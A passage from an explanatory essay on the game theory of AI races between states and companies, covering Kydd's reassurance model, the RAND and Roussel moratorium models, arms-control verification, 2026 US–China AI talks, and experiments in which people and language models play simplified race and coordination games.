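When α is 0.4, an expansionist Bob would also concede, because he would give up little for the chance to exploit Ann on the main issue. When α is 3, even a trustworthy Bob would refuse, because the first step is riskier than the deal it is meant to prepare. A concession separates the two types when

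2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t),

which means between 2/3 and 2 in this example. The upper limit is above the lower one at any positive level of trust below 1/2, so Kydd concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first. But the margin for error shrinks quickly. With trust at 10 per cent, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25, and with trust at 1 per cent it must be between 0.02 and 0.0204.

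In a later book, Kydd used the model to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev disengaged from Europe in a series of steps, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that he was not expansionist.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. As Kydd predicted, larger concessions were more likely to come from trustworthy players, who made fewer than 60 per cent of the smallest concessions but almost 85 per cent of the largest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often on the main issue when the first step was medium-sized, but even then only a little over 40 per cent of the time. With trust at 1/3, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even after a medium-sized first step.

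Many players were too pessimistic. When a rational trustworthy player would have conceded, 43 per cent refused. Those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who conceded.

Such pessimism gives a rational state a reason to be cautious too. Ann's threshold of 1/2 assumes that every trustworthy Bob cooperates. If only 57 per cent of them did, she would need to be 88 per cent sure that Bob is trustworthy before accepting the single deal. Doubt about whether Bob will act rationally on his good intentions therefore makes her less willing to cooperate, just as doubt about the intentions themselves does.

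### Whether racing dominates

Whether reassurance can work depends on what governments want from AI. If each would rather race while the other holds back than have both hold back, they are expansionist in Kydd's sense, and no concession will reveal a trustworthy rival.

| View of the race | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
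| Stag hunt | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes the first ordering to people who want the United States to race. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an influential essay that the survival of the free world would depend on who won. Their case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for complete world domination), and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. If Ann believes all this, holding back alone is the worst thing she can do, and winning alone is the best.

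Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute this ordering. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that a race makes war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, so states face a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. If states believe AGI would be decisive, that can even be a reason not to race, because the side that is behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

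Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject racing, but their first change to the payoffs leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. After setting out the risks of a race, they reduce the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. Each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The game would become a stag hunt only if racing alone were worth less than 3.

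Their other arguments are relevant to that number. A small lead may not be decisive, and a large one may be hard to keep because a rival can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that trains it. Most of the dangers of AGI remain even if only one country races. They add that one country's conduct influences whether the other country races, and a table of simultaneous choices leaves this out. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but this is also true in a stag hunt.

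### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, show that either side can be right. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below 1/2, and otherwise their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

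(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt when the cost is larger than the left-hand side. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 1.6.

| | Ann's payoff if c is 1 | Ann's payoff if c is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Ann accelerates alone | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| Bob accelerates alone | 3.4 | 0.4 |

In the stag hunt, Ann should keep to the baseline if she thinks Bob will do so with probability at least 1.6/c, or 40 per cent when c is 4. But if she is sure he will accelerate, she should accelerate too, however large c is, because she bears c either way and her restraint would protect nobody.

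Two leaders who agree about the danger may therefore still accelerate. Suppose both privately believe that c is 4, but Ann thinks Bob puts it at 1. She expects him to accelerate, so she does too. The same happens if she thinks Bob thinks she puts it at 1. The example supports Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that coordination must rest on common knowledge of the risks, although their model assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards alike.

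In practice, a weaker condition than common knowledge would do, and in this example common 0.7-belief that c is 4 would be enough, by the same reasoning as in the stag hunt with uncertain stags. Each leader would then see at least a 40 per cent chance that both the cost is high and the other leader is ready to hold back.

In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose c is 1 and each country fixes its strategy for the whole race. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable when its ordinary returns exceed those from accelerating alone by 0.07 per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be 0.6. An agreement that is stable while AGI seems distant could therefore fail as AGI gets closer.

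### Four situations in the model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work, would be in a state's own interest. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely. Four variables determine the rest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic size.
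- The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of lost control, C, is what both states lose in a catastrophe. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a lead matters.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

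A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. If its rival pauses, a state that races multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Let L be a state's probability of losing when both make the same choice. It should pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))L − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

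C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)L − 1.

The table applies these conditions with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, first to two evenly matched states and then to two states where one leads by 0.2.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Values of C, level states | Values of C, lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
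| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose a state could turn certain defeat into certain victory by accepting some risk of catastrophe. It would accept a risk of up to 38 per cent if C were 1.6, and up to 10 per cent if C were 8.9. When two states are level, one whose leaders would refuse even that gamble should pause whatever the other does.

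Subversion arises only when one side has a clear lead. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time if both race or both pause, so it has little reason to take risks. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses. Reassurance would not help here, because the frontrunner would be right to expect its rival to race if it paused.

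A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, level states can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8, and each will pause whatever the other does once C exceeds 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, the two cutoffs are 0.8 and 2.2. Here σ measures how loosely winning depends on effort. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

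Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND model. A state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model may still win, and if it does, the danger is over. A pause is therefore a slower but perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, and considerably more attractive than the ban many moratorium supporters have in mind. If a pausing state could never win, pausing alone would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

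### The 15 per cent risk

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent figure on surveys of experts. They report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction is often about 5 per cent. They also cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control, and an older survey that found a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The 15 per cent figure is within this range, but none of these results yields it. The model also requires the extra risk of racing compared with a perfectly safe pause, which differs from the overall risk of advanced AI.

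The same figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a change in one changes the other. The table shows the two cutoffs for level states, first with this link and then with the speed gain fixed at its original value.

| Risk of catastrophe when a racer wins | Cutoffs for C in the model | Cutoffs for C with a fixed speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
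| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

A joint pause becomes stable at the first cutoff, and a joint race stops being stable at the second. If speed rises with risk, doubling the risk from 15 to 30 per cent makes a race harder to rule out, because a more reckless racer is also much faster. If the speed gain is fixed, more danger makes both states more willing to pause. The same four situations occur under either assumption, but the boundaries between them depend on a link between danger and speed that nobody has measured.

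Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of lost control is rising. They cite open letters, polls in which most Americans express concern, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. The Future of Life Institute, where two of the seven authors work, organised some of the letters. This evidence shows that concern has spread, mostly in Western countries, but not that the leaders who would decide on a moratorium share it. The model also assumes that both states know C, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about it for later work.

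### What verification can show

Inspections can give Ann evidence of what Bob's country is doing. Abraham and colleagues argue that inspections would let countries in the AI race signal credibly that they are cooperating, and that no threat of punishment would work without inspections. They describe a proposal, from recent work by Katzke and Futerman and others, for a global consortium modelled on Cold War arms control. The consortium would verify that development is safe through real-time access to the most advanced models, and penalise countries that break the rules.

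Such access could quickly show whether a known model was more capable than the agreement allowed. Faster detection leaves a cheat less time to get ahead, as it does between companies. But access would not reveal a model in a data centre the consortium didn't know about, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of the computers capable of training one.

Good inspections can reduce the need for trust. Suppose we keep the payoffs in Kydd's model but add inspectors, who catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other side to respond. If a cheat is caught, both sides get 0. An expansionist Bob then gets 1 by complying and expects 2(1 − d) by cheating. If d is above 1/2, he complies, and Ann can cooperate with him without believing that his intentions are good.

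For the same reason, she learns little about his intentions from his compliance. Suppose her trust is 1/3, a trustworthy Bob always complies, and an expansionist Bob complies in 80 per cent of years. Her trust rises above 1/2 after four years without a violation. If inspections are so good that an expansionist Bob complies in 99 per cent of years, it takes 69 years. She can learn more from what Bob agrees to than from his record, because opening secret laboratories to inspectors hurts a state more if it plans to cheat.

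The New START treaty between the United States and Russia came into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Inspectors could visit bases at short notice and count the warheads on a missile. The two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and they gave each side good evidence about the other's missiles but little about its wider aims.

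The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Its inspections had worked for nine years, but they depended on both governments continuing to consent, which a good record of compliance did not guarantee.

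### The United States and China in late 2026

The Chinese and US governments have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any limits on it. In September 2026, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. According to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told President Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

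On 25 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November and the State Council promised it in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese statement still used "AI", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

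A Chinese statement afterwards called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way.

In Kydd's model, an agreement to talk is too small a concession to reveal much about a government's intentions, because one that intended to race would also want to hear about its rival's problems. The incident channel could achieve more if the two sides used it. A report of a serious accident would give both governments the same evidence about the danger, and each would know that the other had it. Abraham and colleagues think coordination requires this kind of knowledge.

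*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control. If Beijing concludes that Washington sees little risk, it should expect the United States to race, and in the RAND model its best reply is to race too, even if its own leaders are worried. Trump may be more worried than he sounds and Xi less, but each government has to act on what it believes about the other.

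## How people and language models play AI race games

The models of AI races assume that companies and governments respond sensibly to what they believe about their rivals. Researchers can't test this on heads of government, but they have watched ordinary people and language models play simplified races.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Two players at a time took the roles of rival companies. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount in the experiment's own currency. Ann's payment comes first:

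| | Bob chooses Safe | Bob chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Ann chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that were level shared the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of this was

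maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no risk and kept its earnings from the rounds.

The prize determines what kind of game this is because it is much larger than the payments per round. The table shows Ann's expected total in a nine-round race.

| Plans | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
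|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Ann always Unsafe, Bob always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Ann always Safe, Bob always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann Unsafe once, Bob always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

If players had to be Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, the race would be a stag hunt at the two higher risk levels. But if Bob never responds, Ann can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe choice, at a risk of 10 per cent or less. She has a selfish reason to stay Safe only if she expects him to retaliate.

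From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at the higher risk and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

The figure was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but this comparison is less reliable. The researchers added the low-risk group after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant.

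The rival's last move was a better predictor of what people did. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

There is only weak evidence for the suggestion in the paper's title that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in front were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

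The game also differs from a real AI race in that Bob's setback does not harm Ann, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models ruins both companies. Players could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. Nobody played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company game, with each model playing both sides. They compared the results with the choices of the 340 people.

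| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People differed from each other much more than most of the models differed from one race to the next. A program grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. A model with an average close to the human one may still play differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its sequences fitted none of the eleven patterns.

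Claude Opus 5 had the clearest policy. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when the risk was high. Its opponent followed the same policy, so this was a good way to play. Two companies that always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two that always choose Safe at the lowest risk level, but much less at the others. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, chose Unsafe 12 to 15 per cent of the time whatever the risk. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found similar rigidity in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, where models followed familiar human rules of thumb but adapted them less than people do as the game unfolded.

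The models' choices depended heavily on the role the prompt gave them. A model chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often when told to play a very risk-tolerant executive than when told to play a very cautious one. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of how it would act with a different prompt. The human players' attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

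A model can also give sensible-looking answers without following the game. In a comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The test covered only this model, so the seven models in the main comparison may do much better.

In races with more companies, the payments per round depend on how many choose Safe. If k of the N companies choose Safe, and D = k + 1.5(N − k), each Safe company gets 4/D − 1 and each Unsafe company gets 6/D. Pham and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models in this version, running ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies.

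| Companies | GPT-5-nano: Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano: Unsafe | Payment per round if all are Safe | If all are Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 each | 1.33 each |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 each |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 each | 0.80 each |

Neither model took steadily more risk as the number of companies grew. The comparison can't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the formula also makes safety less profitable in larger races. With five companies, every company loses money in any round where they all choose Safe.

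GPT-5-nano showed some sign of the falling-behind effect. With no personality in the prompt, it chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt described a risk-taker, the leaders chose Unsafe more often, perhaps because they had taken the lead by choosing it often.

### From safety scenarios to standard games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested a wider range of situations. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository and had GPT-5.1 pick out those that involve several parties responding to each other. GPT-5.1 matched each one to one or more of six standard games and wrote a story for each match. It then screened the stories for realism and correct payoffs, which left 1,535. Two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed on 26.

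In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

The collection also includes stag hunts and games of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome is that neither does. The remaining games are two kinds of coordination problem and a simple game without conflict.

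Fifteen models each played both sides of every story once. They reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. The table shows how often some of them did so.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
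| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score for different reasons. Gemini 3 Flash usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the stag hunt, as a selfish player who trusts the other side would. GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, which selfishness can't explain. It may have given too little weight to the chance that its partner would cooperate, or the option with the guaranteed result may have sounded more responsible in a story about AI risk.

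The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern across recent research, in which language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. On average, the 15 models did not fit this pattern, since they did better in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Small changes in presentation made the models less cooperative. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

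One explanation is that the models recognise the textbook game. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions to famous games from their training texts, whereas people have to work them out with limited reasoning. A table of payoffs is easier to recognise than a story about weapons. But removing the story also removes the soldiers, patients and voters whom a bad outcome would hurt, so a player who cares about them has a good reason to cooperate in the story and to defect when only the numbers are left.

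Older results also fit the textbook explanation poorly. In a comparison that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37 per cent, although the textbook answer is to defect. In a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) reports that more capable models tend to reason towards the textbook equilibrium and away from human behaviour. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's capability and how well both sides did.

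They also added descriptions of institutions to six models' prompts to test whether the institutions would help. Without an institution, the models reached the best outcome 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. The mediator is much like the forester who e-mails both stag hunters.

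In Chicken, crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, as models often drove straight on when they read that the other side would swerve. If Ann is confident that Bob will cooperate, she has a reason to cooperate in a stag hunt but to exploit him in Chicken.

These results are better evidence of what models would advise than of how governments would behave. The model reads a page about a minister's dilemma and answers once, without intelligence reports, colleagues to argue with or a chance to see how the rival responds. But if ministers begin to consult such models, it will matter that adding a table of payoffs to the question can change the answer.

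### What people and models expect of each other

The results of these games don't show what the players believed about each other. A guessing game measures those beliefs more directly. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player, who expects the others to choose at random, guesses about 33, and a level-2 player, who expects the others to be level-1 players, guesses about 22. If rationality is common knowledge, every player guesses 0.

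In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played this game in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

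Eleven students guessed 0 against the models. Six explained that the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that all three players would share the prize. The finding that people expect more cooperation from language models therefore rests on four students' explanations, and a guessing game with a single prize is an odd choice for studying cooperation.

Part of the shift may come from practice, because everyone played against people first. In the three sessions where students had already tried other versions before the relevant game against people, the difference in average guesses was smaller and no longer significant. Guessing 0 also doesn't require much faith in the models' rationality. In a group of three, 0 beats any two opponents who both pick the same higher number, so students only had to expect the two models to guess the same number. Both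 models guessed 50, and any student who guessed less than that won.

Newer models guess very differently. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models, 50 times for each kind of opponent. Twenty-one of them guessed lower when told they were playing against AI models than when told they were playing against people. The typical guess among these 21 was 20 against people and 0 against other AIs.

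When the prompt described the opponents as AI models "like you", the guesses were lower still, but only by about one point on average. Kim concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs and both above people, and calls this self-awareness. A one-point difference on a hundred-point scale is weak evidence that the models rank themselves above other AIs. The large gap between guesses against people and guesses against AIs is better established, but a model could produce it just by having read that people usually guess in the twenties or thirties and that computers are logical.

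HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models, including ChatGPT and Claude, overestimate how logically people play this kind of game, whether their opponents are first-year students or experienced scientists, so the models often play "too smart" and lose. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

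How serious this error is depends on the opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students guessed 29 on average against each other. Two-thirds of that is about 19, so Kim's typical model, which guessed 20, would have come close to winning in a large group of such students. The same guess would be too low against people who reason through fewer steps.
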